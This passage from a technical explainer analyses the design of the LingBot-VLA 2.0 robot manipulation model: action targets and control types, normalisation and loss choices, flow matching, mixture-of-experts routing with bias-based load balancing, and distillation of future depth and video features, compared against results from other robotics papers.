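| *Standard deviation* | *23.5°* | *1.6°* |

The absolute targets vary mainly because the starting angles do. Subtracting the starting angle leaves only the movement, which is similar each time.

Robbyant's data shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Relative targets had a standard deviation 31% to 37% as large as absolute targets, depending on the task. With the four tasks combined, the standard deviation was about 0.80 for absolute targets and 0.28 for relative ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that relative targets are easier to learn because the network predicts a local movement instead of an overall arm position.

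The smaller spread of relative targets can help only when the software converts the network's output back into degrees, because the software rescales both kinds of target to a similar size before training. In the example, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation means missing by 2.4 degrees with absolute targets and by 0.16 degrees with relative ones. In Robbyant's data, the same calculation gives errors about a third as large with relative targets as with absolute ones. This assumes that the network's error is the same number of standard deviations in both cases. That may not hold, since a network can make a decent guess at an absolute target by repeating the current joint reading. The data supports the claims that relative targets vary less and that they work better. The smaller spread plausibly explains the better results, but this hasn't been tested.

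Outside evidence makes the practical result more convincing. For *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. For flow-matching policies that controlled joint angles, the average score over real and simulated tasks was 88.0 with relative targets and 79.6 with absolute ones. This gain is smaller than Robbyant's 21 points, and relative targets gave no gain on a task with two real arms (74.6 against 74.7), but they scored higher in nearly every other comparison.

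Feng and colleagues also found that it matters what a target is relative to. The software can measure every step in a chunk from the robot's position at the start of the chunk, or measure each step from the one before:

from the start: target at step k = starting position + r(k)

from the previous step: target at step k = starting position + r(1) + r(2) + … + r(k)

If every predicted value is 0.1 degrees too large, the fiftieth target is off by 0.1 degrees under the first formula and by 5 degrees under the second, because the errors add up. In their tests, measuring from the start of the chunk scored about 10% better on average. Wu and colleagues don't state which formula they used, but they almost certainly measured from the start of the chunk. Their relative targets varied about a third as much as the absolute ones, which would be far too much for a single step of a fifteenth or a thirtieth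 of a second.

With relative targets, a faulty or late joint reading shifts the whole planned movement. Feng and colleagues got the best results with these targets by running only about the first 30 steps of a 60-step chunk before predicting again, whereas policies with absolute targets did better running all 60.

### Joint angles or gripper pose?

With joint control, the network gives an angle for every joint. With end-effector control, it says where the gripper should be, and the robot's software works out the angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. The averages in Robbyant's test were almost equal, but the results for individual tasks were not:

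| Task | Better control | Scores | Distance from the combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a barcode | Joint | 58.7 against 24.0 | Joint closer (0.68 against 1.73) |
| Squeeze ketchup | End-effector | 81.7 against 41.7 | End-effector closer (0.96 against 1.59) |
| Scoop rice | End-effector | Not given in the text | Joint closer |
| Take a bowl out of a microwave | Joint | Not given in the text | Almost equal (0.71 to 0.72) |

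Wu and colleagues propose that one policy may learn a task more easily if the task's movements resemble those in the other tasks. The last column tests this explanation. For each type of control, they compared the middle value and spread of one task's numbers with those of all four tasks combined. A smaller distance means a closer resemblance.

The explanation fits barcode scanning and ketchup squeezing, but it makes the wrong prediction for scooping rice and none for the microwave, so it does about as well as guessing. For the last two tasks, Wu and colleagues suggest that scooping is a regular motion when described by the path of the gripper, and that reaching into a microwave depends on the posture of the whole arm. For example, two arm postures can put the gripper on the bowl, but in one of them the elbow hits the door. They offered both ideas after seeing the results, and neither has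 been tested.

Feng and colleagues found that the better choice depends more on the training than on the task. Joint control usually won when they trained a policy for one robot with plenty of data, especially with flow matching (88.0 against 82.9 with relative targets). End-effector control did relatively better when they trained on two kinds of robot together or adapted a pre-trained model. They say this is because a gripper position means much the same on any arm, while a joint angle doesn't. A near tie in LingBot-VLA 2.0 is unsurprising, because its flow matching should favor joint control and its pre-training on many robots should favor end-effector control. Feng and colleagues caution that their cross-robot test was preliminary, and they didn't test humanoids or jointed hands.

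The two types of control tie on average, but the large differences between tasks are more useful to a buyer. If those differences hold up, it would be worth trying both before choosing one for a particular job.

### Normalisation and the measure of error

Normalisation puts the numbers for different joints on a common scale, so that a joint with a large range doesn't dominate training. Wu and colleagues tried three methods on the relative joint targets:

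| Method | Standard deviation afterwards | Range of the middle 98% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.95 | −3.22 to 3.30 | 55.0 |
| Map the minimum to −1 and the maximum to 1 | 0.15 | −0.42 to 0.40 | 47.5 |
| Map the 1st percentile to −1 and the 99th to 1 | 0.32 | −0.96 to 1.01 | 47.4 |

Scaling movements by their minimum and maximum lets a few extreme ones set the scale. If an elbow once moved 60 degrees in a chunk but usually moves about five, the usual movement becomes 5/60, or about 0.08. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes the values for ordinary movements so close together that the network has trouble distinguishing them.

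Flow matching gives a more specific reason to worry about small numbers, though Wu and colleagues don't mention it. The network learns to output A − ε, the movement minus random noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Because the two are independent, their variances add:

share of variance due to movement = σ² / (σ² + 1)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the normalised movements. With σ = 0.15, movement accounts for only 2% of the variance in what the network has to learn, and noise accounts for the rest. Movement's share is 9% with the percentile method and 47% when normalising by the mean and standard deviation.

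Under both arguments, the percentile method should beat the minimum and maximum because it leaves the movements about twice as spread out, but it scored no better. Wu and colleagues rule out one explanation, that the policy lost its largest movements, because their software didn't cut off values beyond the percentiles. The compression has been measured, but its effect on the robot remains a conjecture, and a gap of about eight points may be partly luck.

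The last comparison is between two ways of penalising errors in training, L1 and L2. L1 adds up the sizes of the errors, while L2 adds up their squares. An error of 2 counts 20 times as much as an error of 0.1 under L1, and 400 times as much under L2. The model scored 55.0 on average when trained with L2 and 46.4 with L1. L2 did better on three of the four tasks, the exception being squeezing ketchup.

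Wu and colleagues say that most relative targets are small corrections near zero, and that L2 fits these more precisely. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that L2 puts less emphasis than L1 on small errors. They explain the ketchup task more plausibly, saying that contact with the bottle produces some unusually large movements and that L1 is less sensitive to outliers.

A better argument for L2 is that flow matching requires the network to output the mean of the possible movements in order to reproduce them in the right proportions. If 70% of the recorded movements that are possible at a given mixture of noise and movement point in direction +1 and 30% in direction −1, L2 trains the network to output the mean, 0.4. L1 trains it to output the median, 1, so the less common movement tends to disappear. Wu and colleagues already used L2 in version 1.0. They didn't examine the movements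 that each policy produced, so it is unknown whether losing the less common movements explains the nine-point difference.

### Other ways to handle different bodies

All these tests kept the 55-slot format, so they don't show whether it is better than another design. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) treats how to represent differences between robot bodies as an open question, and developers have tried several approaches.

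One option is to give each robot its own input and output layers around a shared network. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's GR00T N1 among the models that do this. Each robot keeps its own joints and units, so its data doesn't have to fit a shared format. But a new robot needs new layers, and what one robot's layers learn about its arm isn't directly available to another robot. Robbyant's format instead lets data from any two-armed robot train the same outputs.

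A simpler option is to give every robot a row of the same length without assigning each position a fixed meaning. In *Qwen-VLA*, each robot's numbers go at the front of the row and zeros fill the rest. A sentence at the start of the instruction names the robot, its arms and its control rate so that the network can interpret the row. This can work well. One Qwen-VLA policy, trained for several simulated benchmarks together, succeeded in 86.1% of trials on the easier version of RoboTwin 2.0 and 87.2% on the harder one, similar to LingBot-VLA 1.0's results. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) replaces the written description with a set of numbers for each robot, which the model learns during training.

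*Green-VLA* (2026) argues that padding without fixed meanings adds an error unrelated to the robot's movement, and instead uses 64 slots with fixed meanings. It also leaves unused slots out of training and specifies the robot and type of control to the network. Unlike Robbyant, it converts the opening and closing of a gripper into the grasp of a jointed hand when adapting data to a humanoid. Robbyant's format has separate slots for grippers and hands, so data from the 16 robot designs that have only grippers doesn't directly train the hand outputs.

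*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) challenges a more basic part of Robbyant's design, which puts the joints of every arm in the same 14 slots. The paper compares separate layers for each robot, full sharing with padding, and partial sharing. It favours partial sharing, in which all robots use the same gripper slots but arms with incompatible joints get their own. Robbyant's format gives each slot more training data but risks teaching the network to treat different joints as alike.

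Developers can avoid the problem of different joints by describing only how the gripper moves. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) converts every robot's actions into end-effector movements, using 10 numbers for each of two arms. This narrows the range of control, because those 20 numbers don't cover a waist, a head or a mobile base.

The gripper's position still has to be measured from some point, and the choice can greatly affect performance. *H-VLA* (2026) measures movements from the camera. In a simulated test with a Google robot, removing this feature after some others had already been removed cut success from 85% to 68% in one version of the test and from 81% to 59% in another. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) also favours the camera, and found that mixing data from different robots without a common description can do more harm than good. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot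 whose policy predicts the paths of the head and both grippers from a shared origin, which the software sets at the start of each chunk. People wearing sensors can record demonstrations in the same coordinates. If Robbyant does measure human hands from the camera and robot grippers from the base, these results suggest trying the same reference point for both.

*LAP* (2026) moves furthest from joint angles by describing movements in language during pre-training. It reports an average success rate above 50% on three robots that were not in the model's training data.

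## How does the network choose its movements?

To make one action chunk, version 2.0 uses a table with 50 rows, one for each future step, and 55 columns, one for each slot. It fills the table with random numbers, then adjusts all of them ten times. After that, the columns the robot uses should describe a movement its controller can carry out. The chunk length and the ten rounds of adjustment come from the settings *RoboSeed* used to post-train the released model.

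### One pass through the network

Wu and colleagues write only that version 2.0 has a stronger vision-language model than version 1.0. The *RoboSeed* team identified it as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, which accounts for about 4 billion of the network's 6 billion parameters. Most of the remaining 2 billion or so are probably in the action expert, since the one in Robbyant's published experiments has 1.6 billion.

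The vision-language model and the action expert are both transformers, which are stacks of layers that all work the same way. Each layer begins with attention, which updates every token using information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

For the microwave task, one pass goes roughly like this:

1. Qwen converts the three camera pictures and the instruction into tokens and processes them layer by layer.
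2. The action expert receives a token for the robot's current state and one for each of the 50 rows in the unfinished table.
3. In each layer, every action token produces a list of numbers called a query. The network compares it with a matching list, called a key, from each picture and text token. The closer the match, the more information flows from that token to the action token. The token for step 40, when the gripper should be close to the door, might take most of its information from the patches that show the handle.
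4. After the last layer, the network turns each action token back into 55 numbers, which give the direction in which that row should change.

The 50 action tokens also exchange information in both directions, so the first steps of a reach can depend on where the reach has to end. No information flows from the action tokens back to the pictures and text, so the software can run Qwen once per chunk and repeat only the smaller action expert. Wu and colleagues set out these rules for version 1.0. Their report on version 2.0 doesn't restate them, but nothing in it suggests a change.

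The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls this design a mixture of transformers and lists LingBot-VLA and π0.5 as examples. The action expert is narrower than the vision-language model but has the same number of layers, because each of its layers draws on the corresponding layer of the vision-language model. Some developers separate the two parts more. For example, Nvidia's GR00T N1 runs a slow vision-language model above a fast action expert, so its developers can choose the size and speed of each independently. Older models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA have no action expert, and their language model outputs movements as tokens.

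### From noise to a movement

The network learns to adjust the table through flow matching. Wu and colleagues trained version 1.0 to minimise this quantity:

loss = average of ‖ v(sA + (1 − s)ε, O, s) − (A − ε) ‖²

As before, A is the recorded chunk, ε is the noise, and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement. O stands for the pictures, instruction and joint reading, and v is the network's output, which should match the direction A − ε. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over the whole table. The average covers many recordings, noise samples, and values of s drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

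Version 2.0 clearly still uses flow matching, although its report doesn't write out this formula. The report's diagram shows "noised actions" entering the action expert, and the settings that *RoboSeed* inspected specify ten flow steps. *lingbot-vla-2-stackcube*, a version that Hugging Face user YccHugAi post-trained to stack cubes, used a loss named "L1_fm", in which "fm" presumably stands for flow matching.

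For example, suppose the table contains a single number. The recorded movement is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and s is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network outputs 1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to 1.2.

On a working robot, the software draws a random starting value, say −0.4 again, and adds a tenth of the network's output in each of ten steps. If every demonstrator made the same movement of 0.8 in this situation, a perfectly trained network would output 1.2 at every step. The ten additions of 0.12 would bring the value from −0.4 to 0.8.

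With only one correct answer, a single large step would work just as well. The small steps matter when there are several. Take the cup from earlier, with half the demonstrators reaching around its right side (+1) and half around its left (−1). A perfectly trained network would then output

direction = (expected movement − current value) / (1 − s)

The expected movement is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how likely each one is given the current value and s. Starting from 0.3, the calculation goes as follows (the table shows every second step):

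| s | Current value | Expected movement | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | | |

At the start, the value is pure noise and doesn't indicate which side to take, so the expected movement is zero and the value moves towards the middle. As s grows, a value slightly above zero becomes stronger evidence for the right-hand path. By s = 0.8 the left-hand path is almost ruled out, and the value ends at 1. Starting from −0.3 would lead to −1 in the same way, so the same pictures can produce different movements on different runs.

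If the software took one large step from 0.3 instead, it would add the whole first direction, −0.30, and arrive at 0, which would send the arm into the cup. Taking more, smaller steps avoids this, but each step requires another run of the action expert. Wu and colleagues don't compare different numbers of steps.

A real chunk has 2,750 numbers, and the network adjusts them all together. At every step, each row's adjustment depends on the other rows, so the whole path can go around the same side of the cup. If each row were adjusted separately, the first half of the path might go left and the second half right.

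### Choosing four experts out of 32

A larger action expert could learn more, but it runs ten times per chunk, so the robot would have to wait longer. The mixture of experts adds parameters without adding much computation. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token in a layer goes through the same feed-forward network. In every layer of version 2.0's action expert, Robbyant replaced that network with smaller ones, also called experts. According to *RoboSeed*, each layer has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 32 routed experts, four of which process any given token.

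Wu and colleagues expect the shared expert to learn what most robots and tasks have in common, leaving the routed experts to specialise. A small component called the router makes the choice. In plain notation, their equations for one token in one layer are:

score(j) = u · e(j)

affinity(j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score(j)))

chosen experts = the K experts with the highest affinity(j) + bias(j)

weight(j) = affinity(j) / sum of the chosen experts' affinities

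output = shared(u) + λ × sum of weight(j) × expert(j)(u) over the chosen experts

The token is represented by a list of numbers, u. Each routed expert j has a list of the same length, e(j), which training adjusts. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the expert's score, and the second line converts that score to a value between 0 and 1. K is four in version 2.0, and λ sets how much weight the routed experts get relative to the shared one.

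Here is a smaller example with four routed experts, of which the router chooses two:

| Routed expert | Affinity | Bias | Affinity + bias | Chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | No | |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | No | |

Expert 2 suits this token better than expert 3, but the network chooses expert 3 because expert 2 has a negative bias after receiving too many earlier tokens. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and their weights still come from the original affinities. If the shared expert outputs 0.5, experts 1 and 3 output 0.2 and −0.1, and λ is 1, the result is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.58.

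Many networks use a function called softmax instead of the second line. Softmax makes the affinities of all the experts add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid such strong competition between experts. With the scores in this example, softmax would give experts 1 and 3 weights of 0.86 and 0.14, so expert 3 would contribute much less.

The router chooses experts separately for each token, in each layer and at each of the ten flow steps. For the 50 action tokens, that makes 500 choices per layer for every chunk. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) describes a similar design in the action expert of a smaller VLA, with a shared expert and routed experts chosen for each token.

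Other developers decide in advance what each expert is for, and Wu and colleagues cite models that organise experts around basic skills, body parts or phases of a movement. Wu and colleagues chose not to assign such roles because, they argue, robot body, task and setting are entangled in such varied data. This gives the network more freedom but makes it harder to tell what each expert has learned. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) describes a router that picks one expert per pass and uses it in every layer. This let its developers watch what the robot did under each expert. With one, for example, the robot released an object and drew its arm upwards. Wu and colleagues publish no such analysis, so it is unknown whether version 2.0's experts specialise by robot, by task or by something else.

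### Keeping all the experts in use

A router can easily send most tokens to a few experts, because an expert that handles more tokens early in training improves more, which makes it a better choice for later tokens. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), rarely used experts then learn too little, and heavily used ones become bottlenecks.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training minimises. A common version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability that the router gives it, then adds the products. If two experts each have a share and a probability of 0.5, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If both values are 0.9 for one expert and 0.1 for the other, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Training favours the smaller sum, so it pushes the router towards even use.

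The trouble is that this push competes with the main goal of predicting movements well. Suppose four experts have become good at opening doors, and a run of training examples contains many doors. The penalty pushes some of those tokens towards other experts, even if the predicted movements get worse. Wu and colleagues wanted to keep this conflict out of the training, so they use the bias instead. From time to time, the software counts how many tokens went to each expert and applies a fixed rule:

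new bias(j) = old bias(j) − γ × sign(load(j) − average load)

The load is the number of tokens, and sign is +1 for an expert above the average, −1 for one below it and 0 for one exactly on it. The constant γ sets the size of the change. In the example with four experts, suppose 100 tokens have passed through and each went to two experts, so the average load is 50. With γ = 0.01, one update looks like this:

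| Routed expert | Load | Old bias | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 30 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0.01 |

The earlier token would still go to experts 1 and 3, with weights of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. But if the same experts stayed above and below the average, the sixth update would put expert 2 ahead of expert 3 by 0.56 to 0.54, and the token would go to expert 2 instead of expert 3. An expert with one token too many gets the same correction as an expert with a thousand too many, so balancing is gradual.

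Wu and colleagues count the tokens sent to each expert across many small batches and all the machines used in training. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that counting this widely gives steadier totals and leaves experts free to specialise, because a single batch can be uneven as long as the total is balanced. This should suit robot data, since a batch dominated by single-arm robots could mostly use the experts that suit single arms, while other batches use the rest.

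The method comes from research on language models. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced the adjustable bias, and the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted it for a large language model described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Wu and colleagues credit DeepSeek-V3 for both the bias and the way they calculate affinities. DeepSeek reported better results than with auxiliary losses alone, but it kept a small auxiliary loss to discourage extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text.

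That small loss may be important. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), DeepSeek found that the bias alone did worse than an auxiliary loss, and that combining the bias with a lower-weighted loss worked better. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a more severe failure in a language model that used only one of 96 experts for each token. The bias method made the imbalance worse in the model's lower layers. After 2,000 training steps, the least-used expert received no tokens, while the busiest received nearly 40 times an even share, or almost half of all tokens. The biases had grown so large that the affinities no longer affected which expert was chosen.

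The same could in principle happen in version 2.0. Its affinities all lie between 0 and 1, so if one expert's bias exceeds another's by more than 1, the first ranks higher whatever the token contains. The risk is probably much lower when using four of 32 experts than when using one of 96. Wu and colleagues don't publish the loads, so outsiders can't check how even they were.

*RoboSeed* reports different settings for post-training the model. The configuration set γ to zero, which switches off the bias updates, and instead used an auxiliary loss on each sequence, with a weight of 0.001, and a smaller penalty on the router's scores, with a weight of 0.0001. Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of auxiliary loss, although its low weight limits the conflict. These settings don't contradict their account, which concerns pre-training, but they mean that RoboSeed's results don't test the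 bias method.

A loss on each sequence also discourages specialisation more directly than a count over many batches. If a sequence consists of the 50 action tokens in one chunk, there are 200 expert assignments, and a perfectly even spread would give each of the 32 experts about six. A chunk in which the robot only pulls open a microwave door would then have to use experts that had learned something quite different. Even use may not help much with data from just one robot. Neither Robbyant nor the RoboSeed team has published a comparison of the two settings.

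### Is the mixture of experts better than a dense network?

Wu and colleagues compared two action experts that do about the same amount of computation per token. The dense one uses all of its 0.6 billion parameters for every token. The mixture of experts has 1.6 billion parameters but uses only 0.6 billion for each token. If it has 32 routed experts with four active, like the released model, then those experts contain a little over 1 billion of its parameters, and each token uses about one-eighth of them.

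The team measured the training loss on the pre-training data and the error in predicting recorded movements on GM-100 tasks, up to 50,000 training steps. The mixture of experts did better on both throughout. The prediction error is the more useful measure, because a network with more parameters can lower its training loss partly by memorising the training data.

The experiment supports the claim that the mixture of experts predicts movements more accurately for about the same computation per token, which matters more to a buyer than the reason for the advantage. But the mixture needs more memory, because the idle experts must still be loaded. An extra billion parameters take up about 2 gigabytes in the 16-bit format that the RoboSeed team used to run the model. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the advantage comes from using parameters more effectively, not merely from having more of them.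 The comparison can't show this, because the mixture has almost three times as many parameters in total. To separate the two explanations, they would also need to train a dense network with 1.6 billion parameters.

A better score on either measure doesn't necessarily mean the robot completes more tasks, because both measures average over all the recorded movements and a task can fail in a fraction of a second. Suppose taking the bowl out of the microwave takes 900 steps, or 30 seconds, and closing the gripper around the bowl takes ten of them. One policy is off by 0.10 at every step, which is accurate enough to hold the bowl. Another is off by 0.05 at 890 steps but by 1.0 during the grasp. The second policy never picks up the bowl, even though its average error is lower, at about 0.06.

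The error measurement also uses pictures from the demonstrations, in which the arm is always where a person put it. When the network controls the robot, a small mistake moves the arm to a different position, the next picture looks less like those in the demonstrations, and the next prediction may be worse. A policy that recovers well from its own mistakes can succeed more often than one that matches the recordings more closely.

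The *RoboSeed* team observed how loosely the two are connected in another VLA, ABot-M0, which it trained with vision-language models of several sizes. Each version went through 10,000 simulated trials:

| Vision-language model in ABot-M0 | Average loss late in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.000955 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.000958 | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | About 0.00111 | 83.8% |
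| Qwen3.5-0.8B | About 0.00111 | 80.6% |

The last two had almost the same loss, but their success rates differed by about three points. The 9-billion-parameter version had a clearly lower loss than Qwen3-VL-2B and succeeded no more often. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may come from chance in training, but a lower loss is still weak evidence that a model will control a robot better.

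Running both action experts on the same robot tasks could show the effect of the mixture of experts, but Wu and colleagues report no such test. Their comparison of version 2.0 with version 1.0 can't isolate that effect because so much else changed.

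## Why is the model trained to predict the near future?

One of the GM-100 tasks is to push a ball into a box. The ball rolls once the gripper touches it, perhaps at 10 centimetres per second. At that speed, it travels about 17 centimetres during one 1.7-second action chunk, and the policy gets no new pictures until the chunk ends. If the policy aims at the ball's present position, the gripper will arrive behind it. A policy that anticipates the roll can aim where the ball will be.

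Copying demonstrations already teaches some anticipation, because a person steering the robot would reach ahead of the ball. But each recording also contains the pictures that came next, and training on movements alone doesn't use them. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict what the scene will be like when the chunk ends. They expect the network to choose better movements if it represents where things are heading as well as where they are.

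### Two queries and two teachers

The network doesn't predict the future picture pixel by pixel. It predicts features, the lists of numbers with which another network, the teacher, describes a picture. This is the distillation used in version 1.0, with a second teacher and a later moment added. Each training example goes through four steps:

1. The software takes the pictures from the current moment, t, and from T steps later, where T is the length of the action chunk. For the two robots with the slower control rate, that is 3.3 seconds ahead instead of 1.7.
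2. It adds two queries, Q(t) and Q(t+T), after the picture and text tokens. These are extra tokens, different from the queries that every token produces in attention. They start out the same for every input, and collect information from the pictures and the instruction as they pass through Qwen's layers.
3. The teachers process the real pictures from both moments. The network itself never receives the future picture, so it can't copy the answer.
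4. A small extra network, called a projection, converts each query into a teacher's format. Training then reduces the difference between the two.

One teacher is LingBot-Depth, which supplies geometry. A flat picture doesn't directly show whether a ball is small and near or large and far away, and the gripper needs to know. On its project page for version 1.0, Robbyant says that depth training also helped the model handle transparent objects such as glass vases. The other teacher, DINO-Video, supplies features that describe what is in the picture and how it is moving. Each teacher has its own loss:

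depth loss = average of | P(Q(t)) − D(t) | + | P(Q(t+T)) − D(t+T) |

video loss = average of ‖ R(Q(t)) − Z(t) ‖² + ‖ R(Q(t+T)) − Z(t+T) ‖²

D stands for the features from LingBot-Depth, Z for those from DINO-Video, and P and R for the projections. In both formulas, the first term compares the network's description of the present with the teacher's, and the second does the same for the end of the chunk.

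The single bars stand for an L1 error and the squared double bars for an L2 error.

This training can affect the robot's movements in two ways. Prediction errors adjust the weights that Qwen uses to process pictures, and the action expert depends on those pictures. The action tokens can probably also take information directly from the queries, since Wu and colleagues write that the model conditions its actions on future information.

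Qwen finishes running before the action expert generates a movement, so the future query can't take that movement into account. It predicts what usually came next in the demonstrations. The robot couldn't use this prediction to compare a gentle push with a hard one and pick whichever gets a ball into a box.

### How Robbyant made a teacher for motion

DINO-Video started as DINOv3, a model from Meta that learned to describe images without human labels. DINOv3 processes each image separately, so its features for a sharp picture of a ball are the same whether the ball is rolling or lying still. Wu and colleagues added attention over time, which lets the features of each frame draw on earlier frames but not later ones. They then trained the result on 5 million clips from the internet, egocentric video and robots.

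The training used self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. Each sample had 16 evenly spaced frames. These might span two seconds or twenty, so the network also received the time of each frame. Without these times, a slow roll in a long clip could look the same as a fast roll in a short clip.

Keeping later frames out of earlier features also keeps information about the future out of Z(t), the target for the present. The restriction is needed because the software gets both Z(t) and Z(t+T) from one pass of DINO-Video over a clip.

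DINO-Video gets the earlier frames, while the policy, as far as Wu and colleagues describe it, gets only the current ones. A rolling ball looks like a resting one in a single picture, so the policy has to infer the ball's motion from clues, such as whether the gripper is touching it. When the clues are not enough, the squared error in the video loss favours an average of the possible futures. If the ball was rolling in half of the similar demonstrations and resting in the other half, the prediction with the lowest average error is a blend of both futures, with traces of a ball in two places. Flow matching avoids this problem for movements, but the future query has no such mechanism.

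Wu and colleagues tested DINO-Video on LARYBench, a benchmark from Meituan LongCat, a research team at a Chinese delivery company. BestHub's *LARYBench Introduces an ImageNet‑Style Benchmark for Embodied Action Representations* explains that a small network is trained on a model's features, either to name the action in a clip or to work out the movement, so the score depends on how much information about motion the features contain. One test uses clips of people performing 123 kinds of action, and another uses clips of robots performing 54. The other two tests use recordings from real two-armed robots.

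| | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv3 | DINO-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming human actions (accuracy, %) | **80.35** | 76.19 | 80.21 |
| Naming robot actions (accuracy, %) | 70.43 | 69.06 | **71.97** |
| Movement error, RoboCOIN (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.22 | **0.20** |
| Movement error, AgiBotWorld-Beta (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.24 | **0.19** |

DINO-Video has the best score on three of the four measures and is almost level with V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on the fourth. All three models have about 300 million parameters, so size doesn't explain the results, but the robot clips in DINO-Video's training data might. Training a version of DINOv3 on the same clips without attention over time would show how much the new attention adds. The benchmark supports the choice of DINO-Video as a source of motion features, but it doesn't test whether a policy can predict those features ahead of time or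 whether predicting them helps a robot.

### What Robbyant's own evidence shows

Wu and colleagues show images of the depth and features that version 2.0 predicts for the current and future pictures, next to the teachers' versions. Because the images are similar, Wu and colleagues conclude that the distillation works. The queries have evidently learned something, but the table, the box and most of the robot barely change in 1.7 seconds, so a network that simply copied the present would also get most of the future picture right. The useful part of the prediction is the small area around the ball. Wu and colleagues don't measure how much better the predictions are than a copy of the present.

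Robbyant also reports no robot trials with the queries removed. It credits both the use of future information and the stronger vision-language model for some of version 2.0's gains on GM-100, so the share due to prediction is unknown. In version 1.0, depth distillation barely raised average success on real robots, which isn't very encouraging, although that version learned no future features.

Another Robbyant team tested a related idea in LingBot-VA 2.0, which predicts video as well as actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*. They worried about the same shortcut, because successive chunks of video look so alike that a model can do well by copying. To prevent this, they made the model predict up to three further chunks during training. In simulation, a policy trained this way took 20,000 steps to match the ordinary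 policy's performance at 45,000. LingBot-VLA 2.0 predicts only one chunk ahead, so it may benefit less from the method.

### Tests by other groups

Several teams have trained robot policies with and without future prediction. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), which also uses future queries, is the closest match to Robbyant's design. It reports almost exactly the experiment that is missing for LingBot-VLA 2.0. Both versions keep the queries, and one drops only the loss that trains them to match future features.

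*La-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar test, repeated over three training runs, and *FoMoVLA* (2026) reports one on simulated humanoid tasks. In *Fast-WAM* (2026), Yuan, Dong and colleagues started from a video generator and compared training with and without predicting future video.

| | Simulated test | Success without future prediction (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA Policy* | LIBERO (tabletop tasks) | 91.65 | 97.25 |
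| *V-JEPA Policy* | LIBERO-Plus (the same with altered conditions) | 68.81 | 79.25 |
| *La-JEPA* | LIBERO-Plus | 74.35 | 76.47 |
| *FoMoVLA* | RoboCasa GR-1 | 47.8 | 54.4 |
| Yuan, Dong and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0 | 83.8 | 91.8 |
| Yuan, Dong and colleagues | LIBERO | 93.5 | 97.6 |

Models trained to predict the future did better in every comparison, by 2 to 10 points. The smallest gain came from the only study that repeated its training. All three of its runs showed an improvement, so the effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than the gains in the other comparisons.

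The benefit also varies by task. In Yuan, Dong and colleagues' results on RoboTwin, future prediction raised the success rate from 52% to 88% for passing a block from one hand to the other, but only from 49% to about 54% for opening a microwave.

The same team also trained the policy to fold towels on a real robot, using 60 hours of demonstrations. The version trained without video prediction succeeded in only 10% of trials, far below the versions trained with it. But the best policy in that test was π0.5, which doesn't predict video and had been pre-trained on other robot data. Extensive pre-training may therefore provide some of the same benefit. LingBot-VLA 2.0 has far more robot data than the *Fast-WAM* policies, which had no robot pre-training, so it may gain less from prediction than they did.

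Extra tasks other than prediction can also help. In *FoMoVLA*, training the policy to track how points in the picture move raised success to 55.6%, slightly more than future prediction did. Combining the two gave 56.6%, so their benefits mostly overlapped.

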